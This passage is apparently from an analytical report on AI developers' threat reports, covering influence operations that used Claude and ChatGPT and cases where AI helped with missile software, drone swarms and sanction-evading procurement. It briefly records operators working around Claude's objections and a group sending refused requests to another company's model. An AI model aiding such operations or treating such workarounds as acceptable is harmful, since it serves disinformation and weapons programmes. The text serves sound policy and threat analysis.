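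Advice on whom to fire ordinarily counts as management, but Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that the operator had done most of the planning before opening Claude. Anthropic does not say whether the station dismissed anyone on Claude's recommendation. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

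GTG-84002 had a single operator, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A doctrine file gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions: to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator pursued it through five lines of work:

- about 300 fake influencer accounts
- a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation
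- testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council
- files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan

This is good evidence that AI can stick to one purpose for a long time, but weaker evidence that it can carry a project forward. A file that repeats the mission keeps the hundredth session consistent with the first, but to build on earlier work, the AI also needs to know what the previous sessions achieved. Anthropic describes the mission in the file but says little about any record of progress.

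GTG-84006 involved more people. Anthropic tied it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Its operators used a shared AI agent platform where each workspace had its own long-term memory. Over time they added approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, and one of them loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could then produce material without a person directing every session. A committee still approved the content, which passed from correctors to managers for review.

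The shared memory helped with coordination by applying the same rules in every workspace. But people wrote the rules and approved the results, and Anthropic could not establish how much central control there was. In the most troubling task the operators delegated, Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently believed they were talking to him.

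GTG-54002 needed much less organisation to produce much more. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of about 127 per site. Every request had a fixed format and length limit. Some articles told the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Claude's work was mostly the repetitive production of articles, and hardly any of the evidence concerns planning.

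An operation in rural Bangladesh needed even less day-to-day management. One supporter of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, wrote a program that requested invented news from Claude in batches, and a second program queued videos for YouTube well in advance. Anthropic says the operation needed little human oversight once it was running. The schedule kept it going, and it could have continued for months without any human or AI reconsidering the plan.

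The strongest evidence for AI as a planner comes from three accounts tied to Iranian state propaganda institutions. Claude produced campaign plans, operating manuals, a nine-part portfolio for influence work abroad and complete organisational plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. Anthropic calls it the "main administrative and operational layer" of the three operations. These documents go well beyond clerical work, but Anthropic does not report how closely the institutions followed them or where they had to change them, so it is unclear whether the plans were good.

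### How far the messages spread

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed it because outsiders can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's opinion, but they can observe whether its message spread from the community where the operators planted it into new ones. Nimmo calls this a breakout. The spread has to be organic, so fake accounts that repeat one another do not count. The table gives the 19 ratings in Anthropic's September 2026 report and OpenAI's reports of June 2025 and February, June and August 2026.

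| Category | What it requires | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | The two Chinese clusters of June 2026 (rated together); an Iranian network called STORM-2035; GTG-54004 in Kenya |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | High Five; three others from June 2025; GTG-54002; GTG-84006; GTG-84005 in Malaysia |
| 3 | Breakouts on several platforms | Sneer Review (low, and only if the engagement was real); Fish Food (high); the Burke Institute (low); GTG-84002; the Iranian institutions; the Bangladeshi operation |
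| 4 | Mainstream media carry the message | Trolling Stone and No Bell (both low); GTG-04001 |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | None |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

More than half of the ratings are in the two lowest categories. OpenAI did not rate the Chinese law-enforcement operations, and Anthropic's 2025 summary of the influence-for-hire network does not include a rating either.

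The ratings in the table are rough, so a difference of one category between two cases means little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 although it found no evidence of a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, activity on several platforms without breakout is Category 2. GTG-84002 also got a 3, mainly for being active on several platforms. GTG-04001 got a 4 partly because it broadcast on its own radio station, but the MEK-linked operation got a 2 despite having its own television and radio outlets. OpenAI was also inconsistent, even though Nimmo helped write its June 2025 report. It gave the June 2026 clusters a 1, for activity on a single platform, after writing that the first cluster had posted on several.

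A campaign can also reach a high category with a small audience. Trolling Stone got a 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, but its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and its posts fewer than ten reactions. Fish Food, in a lower category, had a post with more than 150,000 views. The scale records the route a message took. Nimmo warned that even a breakout to policymakers is not the same as impact, since others in a debate may reject a message that a policymaker repeats.

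Anthropic found that influence operations reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed their content. One example is Radio Lengo Songo, which was created in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. In another case, people working for Russian outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, and at least one piece of its text went on air. For one former Sputnik Moldova editor, the only published text that Anthropic could match exactly to their use of Claude was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Nobody knows how much of these outlets' output involved Claude. The outlets had their audiences before they used Claude, so their reach is poor evidence of what AI added.

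A batch of posts from Fish Food supports this reading. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. This is only one batch, but ChatGPT wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so an established audience probably mattered far more than the writing.

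### Staying busy and getting results

An influence operation can continue as long as someone keeps producing content for it, and AI has made that much easier. There is little sign so far that AI has helped operations achieve what their backers want, such as changing opinions, frightening critics or swaying a vote.

The number of posts is poor evidence of success because AI makes each extra post almost free. When a firm had to pay a writer for every article, it had a reason to stop if nobody read them. With a model, it can publish 8,913 articles as easily as 900. OpenAI quotes an update in which the Chinese law-enforcement user counted more than 50,000 posts by their unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. These are the unit's own figures, and it had no obvious reason to understate engagement.

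Operators can also fake the public's response to their posts. OpenAI counted 220 comments written by ChatGPT for one Sneer Review video, which falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in pornography. TikTok displayed 199 comments on the video, so most of them probably came from the operation. In GTG-84005, a Turkish company built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections that let users set how many fake views each target should receive. Anthropic found that one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A client who saw only the view totals would have thought the campaign was popular.

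A marketing firm may not mind if no voter notices its comments, because it has succeeded once the client pays for them and gets a tidy report. Government offices can have the same problem when superiors count posts. According to Nimmo, former employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg, described an obsession with figures such as the number of posts and comments per day. AI that polishes status reports may help an ineffective operation survive by making its paperwork look competent.

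Reports on influence operations also contain hardly any examples of AI working out why an audience ignored a campaign. A propagandist whose article gets no response can't easily tell whether the headline was dull, the account looked fake or readers disagreed, whereas an intruder learns within seconds whether a password works. The Chinese work reports of June 2026 proposed repeated tests of topics and formats, but OpenAI does not describe any results. These cases therefore show less than the best intrusions do about AI diagnosing failure, but more about AI handling administration.

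### When a small audience is enough

An influence operation that reaches few people has not necessarily failed. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, one of which drew fewer than a dozen people. Nimmo at first called this a success but later reconsidered, because nobody can judge whether the organisers succeeded without knowing what they wanted. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for those that do not depend on wide exposure.

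Several of the AI cases are of that second kind. The MEK-linked operation built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. With targets like these, one private conversation might matter more than a million views. The Chinese law-enforcement user claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI thought such claims should be taken seriously, although three of the named targets were still active on X at the end of November 2025.

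The UN testimony in GTG-84002 might have needed to reach only a few diplomats to have an effect. Anthropic gives inconsistent accounts of whether it was delivered. Its overview describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", while its case study says only that delivery was the goal and that Anthropic cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If the speeches were given, this may have been the most effective operation in the report, and a Category 3 rating would be almost useless for judging it.

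### Were they stopped too early?

The developers attribute the small audiences partly to their having intervened in time. A social media company usually sees an operation after it has begun to publish, whereas Anthropic may see the operators still choosing targets and writing material. OpenAI thought Sneer Review was in its early stages when it banned the accounts. Platforms also intervene, and by the law-enforcement user's count they removed almost 200 accounts from the campaign against Takaichi within days. In such cases, an operation's reach on the day of the ban is weak evidence of what it could have become.

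That explanation is less convincing for operations that had time to find an audience. Anthropic says it stopped GTG-54002 early, but the agency's sites were publishing in coordination by 11 September 2025, and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had thousands of articles and nearly three months, at least, to find readers. STORM-2035 had been active for longer. OpenAI first banned its accounts in August 2024, and when the operators returned, their typical tweets still got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

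Spamouflage has the longest record. It is a Chinese network that OpenAI connected to the law-enforcement user through a website mentioned in the user's reports. In 2020 Nimmo found hundreds of its accounts on three platforms, and all the reactions came from the network itself. The campaign against Takaichi five years later resembled its earlier work, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. An AI developer's ban can't explain the small audience, because ChatGPT does not appear to have written the material. The platforms' repeated removal of the network's accounts might explain some of it, because the network loses those accounts' followers too.

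Developers could help settle whether early disruption explains these failures by publishing when each operation began and how its audience grew before the ban. Until they do, early disruption is a plausible explanation for only some of the failures. Operations that were stopped early are also weak evidence of sustained operational support, because they cannot show that AI would have kept them running for months.

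## What carries over from a digital campaign to a weapons project, and what does not?

Much of the work in a weapons project is information work. People have to read the technical literature, divide the job into stages, write software, keep records, fill in purchase forms and make sure one team's output reaches the next. AI did most of these tasks in at least one digital campaign, although purchasing hardly appears in the published cases. Examples include the VoidLink schedules, GTG-10007's stored findings and the Bangui radio station's staff contracts, which would be much the same for a missile maker.

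Weapons programmes have also failed partly because of poor management. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on studies of the American and Soviet biological programmes and concludes that the right information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon, because success also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work. The same factors held back the smaller programmes of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. For nuclear weapons, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a state needs, alongside fissile material and physicists.

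Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful of these cases because its members later talked. The cult attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, after its attempts at biological weapons had failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs its chemical and biological programmes with help from key insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, suggests in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the biological efforts suffered as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task. The cult had a short attention span and gave technical problems little thought. It released one product even though its own tests had shown no effect. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that the United States had exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his into a dead end.

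An AI system that kept the records and compared each result with the plan might have caught some of these mistakes. Because a secret weapons programme can't advertise for a human manager, an AI system would also have been easier to obtain.

This argument is good but proves less than it seems to, because the cult already had the test result and went ahead anyway. It mainly lacked a leader who would act on bad news. An AI adviser can't supply such a leader. The operator of the Bangui station, for example, worked around Claude's objection to the staff scores.

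"Management" also means something broader in Ouagrham-Gormley's work than it does in the digital cases. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes the structure of work as more than a succession of tasks, because it affects how well people learn from one another. The published digital cases show AI producing schedules, contracts and reports, but they don't show it making a group of people better at learning a difficult craft.

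The cult's chemical programme is another reason for doubt. Its sarin killed and injured people on several occasions, while the cult's biological programme apparently harmed nobody. Both programmes had the same leader, so bad leadership can't explain the difference. Danzig's explanation, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, how much carries over from a digital campaign depends on the weapon as well as on the AI.

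### Slow results and borrowed hands

Hackers usually learn at once whether an attempt has worked. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released tons of material and saw nothing happen, so it knew that something was wrong but not what. Bleek calls the causes "somewhat ambiguous" even with insiders' testimony and later analysis of police samples. He thinks the cult probably failed at the start because it never obtained a suitable organism, but he lists several later steps at which it would probably have failed anyway.

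Slow and unclear feedback most impairs the fifth of the six functions, finding out why something failed and revising. It also weakens planning, because revising a plan sensibly requires knowing which part was wrong. The best digital examples of AI correcting itself, such as GTG-20006's rebuilt malware, relied on a quick, clear result showing whether each attempt had worked.

Physical work can give clearer feedback than digital work. A machined part fits or it doesn't, and a failed rocket test is hard to miss, though the reason for the failure may be less obvious. Influence operations are the clearest example of digital work with poor feedback. There are almost no cases of AI diagnosing failures in them, as we would expect if the quality of feedback matters more than whether the work happens on a computer.

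The third function, carrying out tasks, changes even more. AI loses most of the speed that made it so useful to hackers when it has to wait for a person to do physical work. In the Mexican intrusions, investigators counted 5,317 commands that AI ran or helped run for the attackers. If each had been a physical action that took a person ten minutes (an invented figure), the work would have filled about 22 working weeks of 40 hours.

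Records are also less complete when people do the work by hand. A coding agent's notes can start from the real output of its commands. In a workshop, the AI has only what instruments record and what people tell it, and a tired technician may leave out the detail that explains a failure. Vogel makes a related point in *AI and bio-threat assessments* about AI used to look for weapons programmes: it works with data that can be quantified or codified, and misses the tacit side of weapons work. An AI helping to run a programme would miss the same things.

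This limit may weaken. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill a person needs. If an AI could control a laboratory as directly as it now controls a computer, the digital cases would be a much better guide to weapons projects. Somebody would still have to build, supply and maintain the laboratory, and a commercial laboratory could refuse outside orders.

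### Does AI get round tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Spinardi and MacKenzie, two social scientists who studied nuclear weapons design, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is about whether this knowledge can be written down at all. An AI might write down what nobody has recorded yet, but better text won't help with knowledge that can't be put into words.

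MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and later builders would have to reinvent them.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that already had good written information. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the work, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Although the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the project top priority, copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans,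 although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. The two writers acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so some of those four years went into rebuilding industry. Still, the history shows that a detailed description was not enough, and that matters most for an AI that produces descriptions.

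A Soviet anthrax programme offers a cleaner comparison, because the plant that struggled and the institute that designed the weapon belonged to the same state. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team of the designers came to work with them. The plant took five years to achieve production. Three years of experiments went into adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions, and the result differed from the original.

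Stepnogorsk already had plenty of instructions, though an AI could have made them clearer. An AI might have helped more with the three years of adaptation, by suggesting which experiment to run next and keeping track of the results, but nobody knows how much time that would have saved.

Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no single person holds all the tacit knowledge a programme needs. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of using, teams build up shared knowledge that tends to be lost when they split up, and an organisation's habits affect its experiments. If so, tacit knowledge limits what record-keeping and coordination can achieve, as well as hands-on work. Good notes let a stranger resume the VoidLink project because the important knowledge was in the plan and the code, whereas a laboratory team's notes would leave more of it out.

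Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier underestimate the risk. Writing for the research organisation RAND, they break technical success into elements that a language model can describe in words. They also report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

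Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on their RAND paper, they chose him because he had no formal scientific training, learned largely from the internet, and carried a project with many stages from the first idea to the attack. His notes show him choosing between methods and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey argue that what he did was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

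Breivik's case shows that one determined person can teach himself a dangerous technical craft without a mentor, which counts against treating tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up leave little trace. His weapon was also a conventional explosive. Bleek mentions that Breivik's manifesto advocated biological weapons too, but says no evidence has emerged that he could make them. This doesn't prove he would have failed, since he may never have tried. It does make his case weaker evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier.

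The dialogues have a different weakness, which is that they show only that the models could put the guidance into words. Laboratory trials are needed to test whether a beginner could follow it. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners can't recognise critical errors in AI-generated instructions, and that even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions.

The Belfer Center lists reduced barriers as the most immediate misuse risk and says that language models can help to substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasises hands-on mentoring and the muscle and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. The two views may be about different skills. AI seems likely to make experience less necessary for knowing what usually goes wrong, because experts can describe much of that knowledge. It offers less help to someone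 who has not practised the procedure by hand.

Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment that fits this division. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to try to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. Design on paper is largely information work, and AI could plausibly help with it. But the experiment stopped short of construction, where the Soviet and British copiers ran into many of their problems.

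### Materials, accidents and attention

Software costs almost nothing to copy, and hackers can rent or steal the computing they need. A weapons project uses up materials and needs equipment that somebody has to sell, ship and maintain. AI can help with administration by comparing prices and drafting orders, but it can't make a supplier sell.

Buying the equipment is not enough either. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that Iraq bought key nuclear equipment but then needed time to develop the skills to operate it. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, export controls make this harder because a covert programme has to buy from scattered sources whose products may not work together. When they don't, the programme faces new gaps in knowledge and has to do research to fill them.

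*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, warns against relying on these bottlenecks. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology may make equipment and materials easier to get in future, and some kinds of knowledge help people get round the remaining obstacles. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues, by contrast, that a biological threat causes no harm until somebody has physically tested and released it. It judged that the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement is out of date, but the physical steps are still necessary.

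A failed attempt usually does more damage in a weapons project than in a digital campaign. When one of Claude's invented logins failed, GTG-1002 lost a few moments. A false instruction in a laboratory can ruin months of work or injure the person following it. Aum's members accidentally exposed themselves to their own biological products and came to no harm, apparently because the products didn't work. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved its earlier problems, its members would almost certainly have become victims. Damaging failures mainly limit diagnosis and revision, because a group can run fewer experiments. They also make planning harder, because the plan has to be good before anyone tests it.

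The unreliability of current models matters more in a weapons project than in a digital campaign. A cyber attacker can let an AI guess a hundred times and keep whatever works, but a weapons team would have to know in advance which of the AI's suggestions were safe to try. Judging that requires expertise the AI was supposed to replace.

The longer a project takes, the greater the risk also becomes that somebody will notice it. In 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the cult's weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. Ouagrham-Gormley finds a similar pattern in Iraq and the Soviet Union, where the mere threat of an inspection could make a programme stop, move its equipment or destroy documents.

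Hackers and propagandists can replace lost accounts and servers within days, but a weapons group can't so easily replace a laboratory or an arrested specialist. Secrecy mostly affects coordination and administration, because people who can't talk freely can't teach one another, and cautious buyers avoid ordinary suppliers. AI might help a little by reducing the number of people who need to know about the project, but a group that uses a commercial model also reveals what it is doing to the developer.

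Exposure doesn't always lead to discovery. Neighbours of one Aum building complained about a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. American intelligence, however, monitored South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert. A long project gives the authorities more chances to discover it, but they sometimes miss those chances.

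### A hundred targets or ten stages

Many of the digital campaigns could succeed despite failing often, because an intruder who met strong defences could move on to an easier target. A weapons project usually has one product, and each stage depends on the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance against each of 100 targets, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the attacker has about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose a weapons project has ten independent stages, each with an 80% chance of success. The team is sixteen times as likely to succeed at any one stage as the attacker is against any one target, but it needs all ten stages to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

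| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets at 5% each, where one success is enough | 1 − 0.95^100 | 99.4% |
| Ten stages in sequence at 80% each | 0.8^10 | 10.7% |
| The same ten stages, with one retry allowed at each | 0.96^10 | 66% |
| One retry at each, and a 5% risk per attempt that exposure ends the project | 0.9044^10 | 37% |
| No retries, but AI makes five of the ten stages certain | 0.8^5 | 33% |

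If the team can retry each stage once, the project's chance of success rises from about one in nine to about two in three, even though the team is no more skilled. A stage then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so each stage has a 96% chance of success.

The time and risk involved in each retry therefore matter. In this example, the projects that finish need about 12 attempts on average. If each attempt takes an hour, the total is a day and a half of office work. If each takes three months, the total is almost three years, during which the group has to pay its staff, replace its materials and avoid the police. With a 5% risk of fatal exposure at every attempt, the chance of success falls from 66% to 37%.

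The last row applies directly to AI as a manager. If five of the ten stages are pure information work and an AI performs them perfectly, the other five still limit the project's chance of success to 33%. That may be reassuring, because most such projects would fail. But it is also about three times the original chance, and that increase could matter a great deal if the weapon could kill thousands of people.

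These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts seldom are. If all 100 targets use the same software, the attacker's one method may work on all of them or none, and the chance of any success could be as low as 5%. Success at one stage of a weapons project may also be linked to success at the others, because some teams are more competent. Suppose 80% of teams can complete every stage and 20% can't complete any. The average success rate is still 80% for each stage, but it is also 80% for the whole project, and retries don't help. A given programme probably falls somewhere between full independence and full dependence, but nobody has the data to say where.

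A government has to worry about every group that might try. If 20 groups each had a 10.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 90%. With two groups, it would be about 20%. Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and release airborne biological weapons, so the two-group case is closer to the historical record. AI could raise the danger by encouraging more groups to try, even if it barely improved any one group's chances.

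### The novice, the state and the group in between

The comparison depends as much on who is asking for help as on what they are building. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* says AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, the actor's existing capabilities, and the actor's "absorptive capacity", or ability to use new knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, but noted that key evidence is confidential.

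A lone novice has nobody to coordinate and little to administer, so two of the six functions hardly matter. The novice lacks skill, materials and the judgement to notice bad advice. The case of the North Korean IT workers suggests that AI can help a beginner a great deal when it can do the task itself and an experienced manager checks the result. A novice with a physical project has neither advantage. The firewall attacker in Amazon's report, who could follow an AI's plan but not debug it, is a closer digital parallel. Breivik's case is a reason not to dismiss novices altogether, at least for conventional explosives.

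A state programme starts with most of what a novice lacks. It can employ specialists, build its own plants and protect its workers from the police, although foreign inspectors and spies remain a problem. It can also run attempts in parallel, so two teams working on the same stage have the 66% chance from the earlier example without the wait for a second try. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. An organisation of that size has a lot of planning, record-keeping and coordination to hand over to an AI, and experts who can catch the AI's mistakes.

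For a state, AI is therefore more likely to save time and labour than to make an impossible project possible. Better software has helped weapons states before without replacing their experts. In the 1990s, American designers used programs of up to a million lines of code, yet they insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that human judgement was still necessary. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that biological programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much a government invests. Whether a state wants such a weapon at all is a separate question, in which Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic factors.

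The hardest actor to judge is a small organised group with money and some training. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why the biological programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. It failed partly because its head, who had studied veterinary medicine and virology, was not a microbiologist and had no practical feel for working with bacteria.

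Such a group is large enough to need coordination but too small to cover every speciality, so it could use AI for nearly all six functions. Its members may also know enough to spot some of the AI's errors. An AI could have told Aum's leaders that their specialist had the wrong background, and might have taught him part of what he was missing. He would still have had to practise in secret while working for a leader who kept changing his mind.

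## What has AI been seen doing in real weapons work?

In the published cases of real weapons work, AI wrote software, proposals and purchasing paperwork for people who mostly knew their trade already. Nobody has shown that any of it led to a working weapon. All eleven cases come from the later part of Anthropic's September 2026 report. Six concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The other five concern biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

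Anthropic found at least four of the weapons cases during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Its earlier threat reports contained no such cases, possibly only because nobody had looked for them. In most of the eleven cases, the users hid their location or the purpose of the work, and one group used another company's model for requests that Claude had refused.

### The rocket test in Yemen

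GTG-87001 is Anthropic's label for a cell in northern Yemen that ran three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic doesn't name the organisation behind the cell. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, writes that the context makes clear it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, says only that the details appear to point to the Houthis.

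The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write and test the software that steers a missile and keeps it stable. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another reviewing that code and a third doing research. An engineer at Anthropic had divided work in a similar way to build a program for making video games, so the arrangement isn't specific to weapons work. The cell's members still managed the work, deciding which roles to create and what each copy should do, much as the lead of a small engineering team would.

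The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members were asking Claude to work out why. A good answer would probably have needed flight data, which only the cell could supply. Nobody in the other ten cases asked AI to explain a failed test of a physical weapon. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude answered, whether the answer was right or whether the cell ever fired a second rocket, so the case shows that weapons engineers will ask AI for a diagnosis but not that AI can give them a correct one.

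The failure is also weak evidence that the AI's help was poor. Professional rocket makers lose early test vehicles too, and the fault may have been in the motor or another part that Claude did not work on. Anthropic concedes that it had only a limited view of the programme. Its filters also blocked many of the cell's requests, so Claude might have contributed more without the filters.

The group is probably a long way from building either missile in its two larger programmes. Anthropic reports no test of either one, and the group has just lost a much simpler rocket. The two programmes sound more alarming than the rocket, and *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (Harisi, 2026) points out that only the most advanced militaries normally have hypersonic glide vehicles. But AI makes ambitious plans very easy to produce. The developer of the VoidLink malware,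 for example, had schedules for three teams that did not exist.

Anthropic says that it banned every account it could link to the actors in the four weapons design cases, and that this "shut down the whole operation". That claim is too strong for the Yemen case, because Anthropic also reports that the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. The ban ended Claude's contribution, but the cell kept its rocket parts, software and engineers. Anthropic has since launched new filters for explosives and weapons development, which suggests that the old ones did not cover this kind of work well.

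### A drone swarm that reached the workbench

A team that Anthropic calls GTG-27005, probably made up of Russian freelancers, wanted to build a swarm of small attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and strike them without a human decision. The team used Claude Code to write and test the core software and save it directly in their project files. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto development boards, the bare circuit boards that engineers use to test code before building it into a product. Anthropic does not report any flights.

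This is the only one of the six weapons cases with a published starting date. The team began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped by the end of August, so the work lasted about 15 weeks at most. That was quick progress for a few people, but nobody knows how long they would have taken without Claude. The team was specialised and had ties to a university with a federal research centre. It also claimed funding from three Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this, and a team looking for customers has reason to exaggerate its connections.

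Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to the group. The group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, and an investigator looking at any of those eight would have seen a small software business.

The three Chinese cases are closer to office work. In GTG-17001, a user Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and criticise each draft as a hostile expert would. In GTG-17002, a Chinese defence researcher built software with about 16 modules for planning attacks on air defences. The software went through 12 versions, and partway through the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In GTG-17003, a defence intelligence writer who led a three-person team used Claude in dozens of sessions to gather public information on foreign directed-energy weapons and draft briefings for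 senior leaders.

According to Anthropic, the actors in all four design cases (Yemen, the drone team and the first two Chinese cases) already had the expertise they needed and the hardware their software was meant for. None of these cases shows a beginner getting into weapons work through AI. Claude did work that programmers and proposal writers would otherwise have done. The actors could probably have hired or trained such people, but that would have taken time and money and made the projects less secret.

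### A purchasing desk in Moscow

Purchasing hardly appears in the digital campaigns, but the GTG-27006 case shows AI being used for it. The user described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and Anthropic thinks they were probably buying for Russian government and defence customers. Claude looked for suppliers, wrote requests for quotes in three languages, drafted formal tender documents and prepared briefings for the manager's director. Using browser-automation software, it also collected prices and links for roughly 40 items per tender, merged the spreadsheets and kept the office's project-management tools up to date.

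Anthropic writes that this setup completely automated work that would otherwise take a procurement clerk a lot of manual effort. The comparison to a clerk is right because people had made the decisions that carried legal and political risk. The manager apparently still decided what to pursue, and the director received briefings that openly described the purpose as getting round European trade controls.

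Anthropic does not say how many of the goods arrived. One order had apparently shipped before Claude drafted a change of recipient, so at least some of the buying seems to have involved more than paperwork. The case also only loosely counts as weapons work, because one of its five lines of business was a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit, and Anthropic could not confirm that every customer was connected to the Russian government or defence industry.

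Anthropic admits that this kind of activity is hard to detect because each request looks mundane. A request for a quote reads the same whether the part is for a missile or a hospital scanner, so weapons makers may be using AI for purchasing far more often than one published case suggests. Purchasing also suits current models well, because people can easily catch a wrong price in a spreadsheet by checking it against the supplier's offer.

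### Weeks of messages, and one hour

The biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. All five did research that might lead to a vaccine or drug but might also help someone make a weapon.

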